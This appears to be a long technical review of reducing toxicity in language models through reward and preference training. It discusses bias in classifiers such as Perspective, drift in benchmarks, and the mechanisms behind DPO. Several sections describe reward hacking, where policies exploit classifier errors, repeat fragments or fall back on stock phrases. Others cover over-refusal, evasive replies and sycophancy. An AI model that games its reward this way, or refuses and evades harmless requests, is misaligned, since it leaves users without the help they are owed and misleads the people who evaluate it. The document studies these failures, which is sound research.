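In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in this way, using a method they called Reinforce-Detoxify. They hoped to reduce toxicity without teaching the model to treat minority groups as a toxic subject. Their classifier was based on BERT, a text-reading model of the same type as RoBERTa, and was trained on the Civil Comments data.

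The classifier learned six tasks at once. Two were to tell toxic comments from harmless ones and to identify the kind of toxicity. The other four were to recognise which genders, religions, ethnicities and sexual orientations a comment mentioned. Each task had its own final layer and shared the rest of the network. Learning to recognise identity words as such is meant to make the network less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity. Only the toxicity output served as the reward.

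For the toxicity task, Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as harmless only if none had. They left out about 396,000 of 1.8 million comments, which some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. The classifier was therefore not trained to judge the toxicity of these borderline comments, and its accuracy on the clearer ones reveals little about how it scores borderline replies.

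During training, GPT-2 continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 20 tokens. The reward was positive for harmless continuations and negative for toxic ones, with the usual KL penalty subtracted. Faal and colleagues then subtracted the net reward of the continuation the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token, so a sampled continuation became more likely only if its net reward was higher than that one's.

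They set a target for the KL divergence, 18 nats, and let β adjust itself. After each batch, the following rule updated β:

e = KL/18 − 1, limited to between −0.1 and 0.1

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the policy has drifted 20 nats, e reaches its maximum of 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the policy is still close to the reference model, β falls by 1% at a time until the reward can move the policy further away. A limit of 18 nats is loose for 20-token continuations, because the policy can drift by almost one nat per token if the KL divergence covers the whole continuation, as it usually does.

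The team tested the policy on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless prompts, sampling 20 continuations per prompt. On the toxic prompts, training reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.64 to 0.17 and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 70% to 4%. On the harmless prompts, the figures fell from 0.36 to 0.12 and from 23% to 0.5%. The best alternative in the comparison, further training on non-toxic text, reduced expected maximum toxicity only to 0.49 on the toxic prompts and 0.29 on the harmless ones.

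To test for identity bias, they used BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, ethnicities and religions. Expected maximum toxicity fell during training from 0.50 to 0.22 for prompts about African Americans and from 0.46 to 0.21 for those about European Americans, so the gap almost closed. The text stayed about as fluent for most groups, judging by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, but for religion perplexity rose from 71 to 95.

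These results don't show that the six-task classifier reduced the bias. It classified comments better than a version trained only on toxicity, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.77, but Faal and colleagues never trained a policy against the simpler classifier. Any reward that pushes all scores towards zero will also shrink the gaps between groups. They also didn't check whether the continuations were still about the people in the prompts. In one example, the prompt is about what two Asian girls are discussing, and the trained policy continues it with a harmless but muddled remark about a film, its studio and its "remaining key players", without mentioning the girls.

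They also trained a policy without the KL penalty. Several of its continuations began like a news report ("The Government has said that") and then repeated a fragment such as "Recomm" until they reached the length limit. This repetition gets a high reward because it contains nothing toxic.

### Lower scores and human ratings

Faal and colleagues relied on Perspective's scores and collected no human ratings of toxicity. A year earlier, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind had collected both Perspective scores and human ratings, though they did not use reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three ways to make its output less toxic.

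- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained new models on the rest. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** A BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments scored up to four continuations of each prompt. The system returned the first one with a toxicity below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if there was none.
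- **Steering.** A method called PPLM (plug and play language models) uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to push each next word away from toxicity while keeping it close to the original prediction.

Filtering the output is closest to reward training because it is a form of best-of-n sampling, with n at most 4. It moves the replies at most 0.64 nats from the original model, compared with 18 nats in Reinforce-Detoxify. Steering also works with fixed reward models instead of probes. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, add such a model's score to the logit of each candidate token. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires extra computation during generation.

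The table shows Perspective's scores over 25 continuations per prompt. The last two columns give the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Any toxic continuation, toxic prompts | Any toxic continuation, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.47 | 87% | 44% |
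| Strictest data filter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 0.66 | 0.37 | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate the toxicity of about 300 continuations from each setup, with at least three raters per continuation. They oversampled texts with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this. With few exceptions, the average human toxicity rating fell along with the average Perspective score.

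Among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the average score stayed at about 0.85 however strong the intervention. But Welbl and colleagues found that the average human toxicity rating of these texts fell to nearly zero as the intervention grew stronger, so most of them were false positives.

Both findings can be true at once, partly because the accuracy of a classifier's scores depends on how common toxic text is. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate for a collection in which half of the texts are toxic, so that four in five texts with that score are toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If an intervention reduces toxic texts to 1 in 100, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the original collection, the odds at that score shrink by a factor of 99, to 4 to 99. Only about 4% of texts with that score are then toxic, even though the classifier hasn't changed and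 the policy hasn't exploited any weakness in it.

The same arithmetic helps explain a disagreement about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Welbl and colleagues say they are, while Hartmann and colleagues say they aren't, because Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic. Scores calibrated on such data can be far too high for the output of a model that is rarely toxic.

The evidence for the false positives is thin where the interventions were strongest, because only three of the rated samples scored above 0.75 with all three methods combined. The overall rank correlation between raters and Perspective also didn't decline steadily. It was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 with the strictest data filter, 0.17 with the output filter added, and 0.49 again with all three methods. The raters also disagreed among themselves about sarcasm, quoted insults and neutral reports of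 violence.

Even so, the false positives limit what further training against the same classifier can achieve. Once most of the remaining high scores are mistakes, a policy that reduces them is mainly learning to avoid harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubted whether lowering the scores further would make any difference to readers.

The strictest data filter also damaged the model's general ability. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well models keep track of a longer passage, fell from 50% to 35%, below the smaller model's 42%. Yet raters found text from the filtered and steered models about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, with differences of at most four percentage points. Ratings of short samples are therefore not enough to detect this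 kind of damage.

### Avoided words and topics

Training against a classifier that overrates the toxicity of harmless mentions of a group rewards the policy for avoiding such mentions. Suppose the classifier adds 0.2 to the toxicity score of a harmless reply because it contains the word "gay". By the formula for the best policy, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the reply's probability, relative to an equally harmless reply without the word, by exp(−2), or about 0.14. At β = 0.02 the factor is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The average toxicity score improves as such replies disappear, but readers don't benefit.

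Welbl and colleagues found this error in Perspective's scores for their own models' output. In the original model's output, 0.7% of all continuations mentioned the word "gay", but 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 did. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of high-scoring continuations mentioned it. One of the researchers read a sample of 50 and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The word therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether text is toxic, but a policy trained on the score would learn to avoid it whether or not the text was toxic.

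In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how well language models could still predict harmless tweets after detoxification. They applied several methods to GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, and GeDi, which uses a smaller language model to steer GPT-2. All of these methods depend on the same Civil Comments labels as many toxicity classifiers, though none is reinforcement learning. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on ordinary harmless tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

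Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels, which link identity words to toxicity and wrongly mark some harmless comments as toxic. They found that stronger detoxification worsens the effects.

Xu and colleagues cite reports from 2018 that Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Each refusal to discuss Islam would have counted as a success on a toxicity measure, even though the chatbot was treating Muslim users' religion as unmentionable.

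Avoidance is easy to miss in the usual measures of language model quality. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how far output filtering can raise the loss. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, filtering can divide a text's probability by at most 1/ε, so the loss on a text of n tokens rises by no more than −log(ε)/n per token. For example, a filter that rejects each text about women with a probability of three-quarters, and rejects nothing else, would add only 0.014 per token at most on texts of 100 tokens.

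The same is true of reward training. In the example above, the word "gay" lowers a reply's log-probability by 2 nats at β = 0.1. This makes such replies seven times rarer relative to others, but spread over 100 tokens, it adds only 0.02 per token to the loss. A much more direct test is to count how often the policy mentions each group, before and after training, on prompts that call for such mentions.

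The differences in loss that Welbl and colleagues did find were therefore probably signs of a larger effect. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans originally had the lowest loss, and filtering raised it the most.

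### Lost dialects

Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of African American English, which has its own grammar, spellings and expressions. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. Perspective gave the African American English tweets an average toxicity of 0.36 and scored 28% of them above 0.5, compared with 0.26 and 15% for the other group. The two groups contained different tweets, so the gap may partly reflect their content. If dialect alone caused the same 0.10 gap between two of a policy's replies, training at β = 0.1 would reduce the probability of the African American English reply, relative to the other, to about a third of its original value. At β = 0.02, the relative probability would fall to about 1/150 of its original value.

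Xu and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each form of English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Applying methods trained on news-site comments to Twitter explains some of the general loss of quality, but it doesn't by itself explain why the loss was so much greater for African American English.

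The researchers also had GPT-2 and its detoxified versions continue 50 tweets in each variety of English, and asked crowdworkers which continuation was better. The detoxified models did worse on African American English in topic, fluency and style, with the largest drop in topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations on topic only half as often after a tweet in African American English as after one in the other variety. A speaker of the dialect would therefore get less relevant answers or have to write differently.

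Human ratings also cast doubt on the classifier's scores for African American English. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective found at least one toxic continuation for 72% of tweets in African American English and 59% of the others. After the strictest data filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters gave continuations for the two groups similar toxicity ratings. The averages were 0.11 and 0.10 for the original model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered model, with standard errors of up to 0.04. With 100 samples per setup, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the ratings don't support a difference as large as the one in Perspective's scores.

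The problem extends to other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues report in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test with the opposite error, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Training a multilingual policy on these scores would discourage it from using German and do little to reduce its insults in Hindi.

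### Stock phrases

In the four-reply example, the stock phrase had a better toxicity score than the civil answer. A phrase such as "Thank you for raising this important issue" fits any subject, and the policy only has to generate it once during training for PPO to start making it more common.

The repeated fragments from Faal and colleagues' run without a KL penalty are an extreme version of this. A KL penalty prevents gibberish but does less to prevent stock phrases, because they are fluent and the reference model already uses them. At a given toxicity score, the penalty even favours a common phrase over a careful answer that the reference model rarely gives.

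None of the usual toxicity metrics can detect this failure. If every sample for a prompt is the same polite sentence, expected maximum toxicity is very low. Perplexity doesn't help much either, since stock phrases are predictable and may lower it. A simple check is to count how many different replies a policy gives to unrelated prompts, and to ask people whether each reply answers its prompt.

### Hostility without marked words

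Classifiers respond strongly to slurs and swear words, so they tend to miss contempt expressed in ordinary words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers need some background knowledge to recognise. It also missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, while often flagging posts that countered hate speech or used a reclaimed slur within the group it targets.

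Perspective can make large errors on related tasks. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which its F1 score for detecting incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off. In another study they cite, it recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level. Incivility isn't the same as hate, and Perspective was not built to detect either, but a trainer who uses its score to reward civil behaviour relies on it for this kind of judgement.

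Such errors can matter even if the policy learns nothing new. Suppose a model answers a prompt civilly half the time, with an open insult 30% of the time and with veiled contempt 20% of the time. If the classifier gives the civil and the contemptuous replies the same low score, training removes the insults without changing the ratio of the other two. Contempt then makes up 29% of the replies, although the average toxicity score has fallen sharply.

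Whether this happens in practice is less clear. The tests above used posts written by people, not replies from a trained policy. In Welbl and colleagues' study, raters could have marked veiled contempt as toxic, yet average toxicity ratings still fell. This is evidence against a large increase in veiled contempt, at least for those methods and for 100-token continuations of web text. Faal and colleagues' policy moved much further from its reference model, and nobody checked it in this way.

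### When a fixed classifier changes

Someone who downloads a classifier's weights can keep them unchanged indefinitely, but Jigsaw has updated Perspective without always telling its users.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. The number of the dataset's full sentences in the top quarter of Perspective's scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

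These changes can look like progress in detoxification. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.33 when it was published in late 2022. A few months later, the same continuations scored 0.24. Anyone comparing a rival method's new scores with the published figure could have reported an improvement of almost 0.1 even if the rival method was no better. Scores for other methods changed by different amounts, so subtracting a constant can't correct for the update.

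Rescoring also changed the rankings of models. HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers, had tested 37 language models over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. They advise researchers to publish their models' output with the date of scoring, and to rescore the output of older methods before comparing them with new ones.

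The numbers from Reinforce-Detoxify may show the same drift. Faal and colleagues reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.36 for GPT-2 before detoxification on harmless prompts, while the original 2020 study reported 0.51. They drew 20 samples per prompt instead of 25 and used fewer prompts, but an update to Perspective could easily explain part of the gap. Comparisons among their own models are more reliable if they scored them all at about the same time.

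A classifier with fixed weights can become less accurate as training changes the text it scores. The false positives in Welbl and colleagues' study show this.

### One classifier for training and testing

If the same classifier provides the reward and the final score, a policy that exploits the classifier's errors will also score well in the test. For example, if the classifier wrongly treats the word "gay" as toxic, a policy that learns to avoid the word earns a higher reward during training and a lower toxicity score in the test. The run described on FriendliAI used the open classifier Detoxify for both, so its results can show that PPO worked but not that the text improved.

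Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and found this circularity throughout the field. Researchers used its scores to remove documents from training data, to label examples for new detoxification methods, and to evaluate the resulting models. At each stage, they often used a cut-off that they didn't report to label text as toxic or non-toxic. Errors introduced in the training data then went unnoticed in the evaluation.

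Welbl and colleagues only partly addressed the problem. They trained a separate BERT classifier to filter the output so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade it, but they still used Perspective for the training data because it matched the test most closely. Faal and colleagues also trained their own classifier and tested with Perspective. But both BERT models learned from Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled using its own definition of toxicity. Two classifiers that share labels are likely to make the same mistakes about dialect and identity words, so a good score from the second is weaker evidence than it appears. Human raters with different instructions, or a classifier built from other data, would be a more independent test.

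### Replacing or retraining the classifier

Anyone who depends on Perspective will have to replace it before the service ends on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to compare a new policy with an old one by scoring both. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on new replies.

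They also reviewed the alternatives but did not test them. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, comes from Unitary and was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it shares much of Perspective's concept of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which would repeat the old problem. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users define toxicity in a written policy, but two studies that use the same model with different policies measure different things.

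Hartmann and colleagues argue that no available classifier both keeps its versions fixed and states clearly what it measures. For now, they recommend using human labels where possible, or open models with a recorded version. When a general language model is the judge, they recommend disclosing its instructions in full. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse. Changing the benchmark can matter as much as changing the classifier. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports significant discrepancies in how established toxicity benchmarks behave, and examines the choice of model, metric and task as sources of bias.

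A new classifier can also remedy reward hacking if it corrects the errors that the policy exploited. The best place to find those errors is in the trained policy's replies. Raters should check the replies with the highest toxicity scores, where false positives collect, and a random sample of those with low scores, which may contain stock phrases and veiled hostility. The trainer can then add the corrected labels to the classifier's data, retrain it and start a new run. Better toxicity labels won't discourage stock phrases, though, because these are harmless and even a more accurate classifier will give them low toxicity scores.

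Better labels for identity words and dialects are harder to obtain. Xu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions given to raters, which makes labelling more expensive, and describe the automatic debiasing methods of the time as far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues were more hopeful that less biased classifiers could reduce the harm to minority groups. The multitask classifier in Reinforce-Detoxify was one attempt to build such a classifier. Testing it properly would require training one policy against each version of the classifier, both to the same KL divergence, and having raters judge whether the replies still discuss the people in the prompts.

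After retraining the classifier, the trainer should normally restart from the original reference model rather than the detoxified policy. PPO can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. If the old reward has made harmless replies about gay people 22,000 times rarer, the policy will hardly ever produce one for the corrected classifier to reward.

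## Training against a learned preference model

Raters who compare two replies can see the prompt, so they can mark down a stock phrase or veiled insult that a toxicity classifier would miss. A preference model learns from these comparisons, and training on its scores can avoid several of the failures described above. But the preference model also learns from whatever else influenced the raters, including a liking for refusals.

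### From comparisons to scores

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, each reply y has a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss on each pair:

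loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One reply is a joke about taking up the bagpipes, and the other is a refusal to discuss revenge. A rater who is asked to pick the less harmful reply chooses the refusal, but the preference model scores the refusal 0.2 and the joke 0.7. The model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(−0.5), or 0.38, so the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so a gradient step of size 0.5 raises the refusal's score to 0.51 and lowers the joke's to 0.39. The probability of the rater's choice is now 0.53, and the loss is 0.63. In a real model, the step changes shared weights, so the scores of similar replies change too.

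If many raters judge the same pair, the gap between the two replies' scores approaches the logarithm of the odds. It is 0.85 if 70% choose the refusal and 2.94 if 95% do. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters chose one reply, not how much better that reply was. The formula also doesn't set a zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 1.2 can mean different things for different prompts.

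DPO uses the same loss but replaces r(y) with β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. To match a 70% preference at β = 0.1, DPO has to multiply the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one by about 4,800. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the trained policy gives the chosen one 99.98% of the time. PPO ends at the same policy if the preference model has learned the 70% exactly. A modest majority among raters, including one in favour of refusing, can thus become near certainty in the policy.

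### What a "less harmful" label mixes together

Many studies use comparisons that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training then treats as the rejected reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

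Harmlessness covers several things. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, uses "harmfulness" to include both harm to the user and help with the user's harmful aims. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that has an AI judge consider whether a reply is offensive or discriminatory, whether it helps with a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. The judge gives one yes or no answer to all three questions, so a polite recipe for poison and a rude but sound piece of medical advice could both get a yes. Such mixed labels are widespread. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, reports that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

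The training labels for a preference model show only which reply raters chose, so the model can learn to reward any feature that chosen replies tend to share, such as tone or refusal. Length can become such a feature by accident. If raters usually choose refusals on red-team prompts, and refusals are short, the model can learn to score short replies as more harmless. On helpfulness prompts, it may learn to favor longer replies.

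Agreement with the user can also become part of the reward. Li and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from less than 0.4 before training to more than 0.8 after PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness comparisons taught the models sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever a user claims. But most of the rise came from the initial fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate the chosen replies and doesn't use comparisons. A polite "yes" to a stereotype contains no abusive language, so a toxicity score may not reflect the change.

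### Different rewards, different failures

A policy trained on a toxicity classifier tends to lose words, dialects and topics that the classifier overrates as toxic, while one trained on a preference model is more likely to stop answering certain kinds of question. Suppose raters choose a refusal over an answer four times in five on prompts about burglary. The preference model learns a gap of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of refusing. It might apply half of that gap to a similar-looking but harmless question from a driver who has locked the keys in the car. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by 1,024. If the reference model refused this question one time in a thousand, the optimal policy refuses it about half the time.

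A classifier that scores only the reply would give the refusal little advantage here, because polite instructions for opening a car door aren't toxic. The helpfulness comparisons in a preference model's training data partly counteract the refusals, but mainly on prompts like those in that half of the data.

### Anthropic's evasive assistants

*Constitutional AI* reports that Anthropic's previous assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies after an objectionable question. A policy memo from Anthropic explains that crowdworkers "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests". The preference model had therefore learned the raters' choices correctly, but those choices differed from what Anthropic wanted. The gold-model experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton leave out this kind of error by design.

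Anthropic wanted an assistant that explains its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it. In *Constitutional AI*, researchers trained some models with feedback from an AI system that applied written principles, and others with human feedback for comparison. Crowdworkers then compared replies from the models with 52 billion parameters. The models trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human feedback.

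The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The researchers give this as the reason their purely helpful policy and their helpful-and-harmless policy didn't differ more in harmlessness. Under other instructions, the same replies could have produced a larger gap. A harmlessness score from human comparisons therefore means little without the wording of the raters' instructions.

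### Measuring evasiveness separately

Toxicity and evasiveness need separate measurements, because a reply can avoid being toxic by being evasive. Kim and Lee (2024) measured both, along with coherence, in *Adversarial DPO*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of Anthropic's data and had it write two replies to each of the remaining prompts. A 13-billion-parameter chat model then labelled one reply as chosen and the other as rejected. They trained one policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

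For their own method, ADPO, Kim and Lee first trained the model on 8,000 dialogues with unsafe replies, each carrying a special marker. The model then wrote toxic replies whenever the marker was present. ADPO makes these replies less likely too, so the training data includes explicit examples of toxicity in addition to the chosen and rejected replies. For a fairer comparison, Kim and Lee also applied ordinary DPO to the model trained on the unsafe dialogues.

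GPT-4 judged the results on two sets of conversations. In Bot Adversarial Dialogue, people try to provoke the chatbot. Blended Skill Talk consists of ordinary conversation. The table gives the percentage of replies with each property.

| Policy | Provoked: coherent | Provoked: evasive | Provoked: toxic | Ordinary: coherent | Ordinary: evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start without unsafe dialogues | 86.0 | 35.1 | 4.7 | 91.3 | 9.4 |
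| The same after DPO | 91.5 | 56.0 | 0.1 | 81.5 | 23.7 |
| Start with unsafe dialogues | 73.8 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 98.5 | 2.2 |
| The same after DPO | 89.8 | 41.5 | 0.2 | 87.7 | 10.9 |
| The same after ADPO | 92.6 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 2.7 |

On the 772 test dialogues in the first set, the model that had not seen the unsafe dialogues gave about 35 fewer toxic replies after DPO but about 160 more evasive ones, often such as "I don't know". In one example, a user who has lost his job asks for help burning down his boss's house. The DPO policy asks for a moment to understand the question, while the ADPO policy tells him not to resort to violence and suggests talking to a friend. Evasiveness also more than doubled in ordinary conversation, where only 0.2% of the replies had been toxic to begin with.

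From the same starting model, ADPO added far less evasiveness than DPO but left more toxic replies, roughly nine to DPO's two. The paper's text puts all of ADPO's toxicity figures below 1%, but its table gives 1.2%. Kim and Lee trained each policy only once, and the best DPO and ADPO policies used different values of β and different amounts of training, so some of the gap may come from how far each policy moved from the starting model. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of three human annotators only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.776 on 300 replies.

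Kim and Lee think that DPO favours evasive replies because these earn a moderate reward under almost any criterion. Their measurements suggest another possible cause. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies in a pair. If training makes the chosen reply half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to replies outside the pair. Kim and Lee report a "KL divergence" on the chosen replies of −2.0 for DPO and 0.06 for ADPO. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so the figure is probably an average log-probability ratio. If so, DPO made the chosen replies less likely than they were under the reference model, and evasive replies such as "I don't know" may have gained some of the lost probability.

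### Over-refusal since 2024

Recent research mostly calls the problem over-refusal, which means rejecting a request that looks unsafe but is harmless. It remains common. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) lists several benchmarks for measuring it and two families of remedies. One changes the training so that the model better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The other shifts the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. The paper adds that researchers still have a limited understanding of why models with correct safety labels reject harmless requests.

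Part of the answer may lie in how training on one prompt affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks the probability of refusal while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learns to refuse toxic prompts. Early in training, refusals also become more likely on harmless prompts that merely look toxic. Each training step changes weights the model uses for all prompts, so the effect on one prompt carries over to another to the extent that the model processes the two similarly. The proposed remedy is contrastive training before safety training, to make the model separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

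The experiment used supervised training on refusals, without preference comparisons. PPO and DPO also change shared weights, so they are likely to cause similar spillover, but its size could differ because the KL penalty and the helpfulness pairs limit it.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies the parts of harmful prompts that trigger refusals. Models were more likely to refuse harmless queries that were closer in meaning to these triggers, even when the researchers rephrased the queries to different degrees. The researchers then wrote harmless training examples that resembled the triggers. These worked better than general harmless examples, substantially reducing over-refusal while keeping strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The method relies on GPT-4o to extract the triggers, which can introduce errors. For preference training,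 the finding suggests collecting comparisons on harmless prompts that resemble the red-team ones, so that raters have a reason to choose an answer over a refusal.

### Why toxicity can stay the same

Preference training doesn't always reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues found little change in their four models. They repeated the test with toxic and harmless prompts, each combined with instructions to behave either morally or toxically. The changes stayed small in all four settings and were often within the margin of error.

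Li and colleagues blame the chosen replies, of which 5.7% were toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. These shares give a rough estimate of how much toxicity mattered to the raters. If the two replies in a pair were toxic independently of each other, exactly one was toxic in about 13% of pairs, and raters chose the non-toxic reply in 61% of those. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score penalty of 0.44 for a toxic reply, about half the score gap that corresponds to a 70% majority. The other 87% of pairs provide no evidence of how raters weigh toxicity, because either both replies were toxic or neither was.

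Weak labels can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used β = 0.05 for PPO, and at that value even a penalty of 0.44 would make toxic replies thousands of times rarer under the best policy. Either the preference model hadn't learned the penalty or the policies stopped well short of the best one. Both are plausible, because the preference model predicted the raters' choices poorly and the learning rate for the two largest models was only 0.00000002. The study reports no KL divergence, so it is hard to judge how far training moved the policies. The result covers one common training recipe and doesn't show what longer training on the same comparisons would do.

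Other behaviour changed more than toxicity did. When Li and colleagues showed the models descriptions of morally wrong actions, the share that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 57% to 38% after PPO and to 40% after DPO. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25% on average. The models' output also became more predictable, possibly in part because of a growing share of stock phrases. Llama's perplexity on its own text fell from 6.38 to 5.72 with PPO and to 5.94 with DPO. A little under half of PPO's drop was already present after the initial fine-tuning.

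### Whether DPO removes toxicity or hides it

When toxicity falls, the model may have lost the ability to produce toxic text, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters). They generated 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, they labelled the model's ordinary continuation as preferred and one that a probe had steered towards toxicity as rejected. No human raters were involved, so the experiment is informative about DPO but not about human preferences.

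Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a fixed "value vector", which it multiplies by its current activation and adds to the model's internal state. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more likely as the next token. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe.

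DPO reduced the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic text. Perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were almost unaltered. But their neurons activated less, because many small changes in earlier layers had moved the internal state away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors without removing them. For example, when the prompt was just "Holy", the original model's most likely next token was a swear word. DPO made "cow" the most likely, but the swear word still ranked fourth. A small edit to the weights brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

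Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) challenged this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in the other two. It should have produced almost all of the reduction if those neurons explained DPO's effect.

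Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly shifts the activations of neurons throughout the model. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contribute less to toxicity and the rest contribute more, and the overall reduction is the small difference between these opposing effects. Of the neurons that contribute less, some push the model towards toxic words and activate less after DPO, while others push it away from such words and activate more. Copying the post-DPO activations of all these toxicity-reducing neurons into the original model reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and nearly as much in the other two models.

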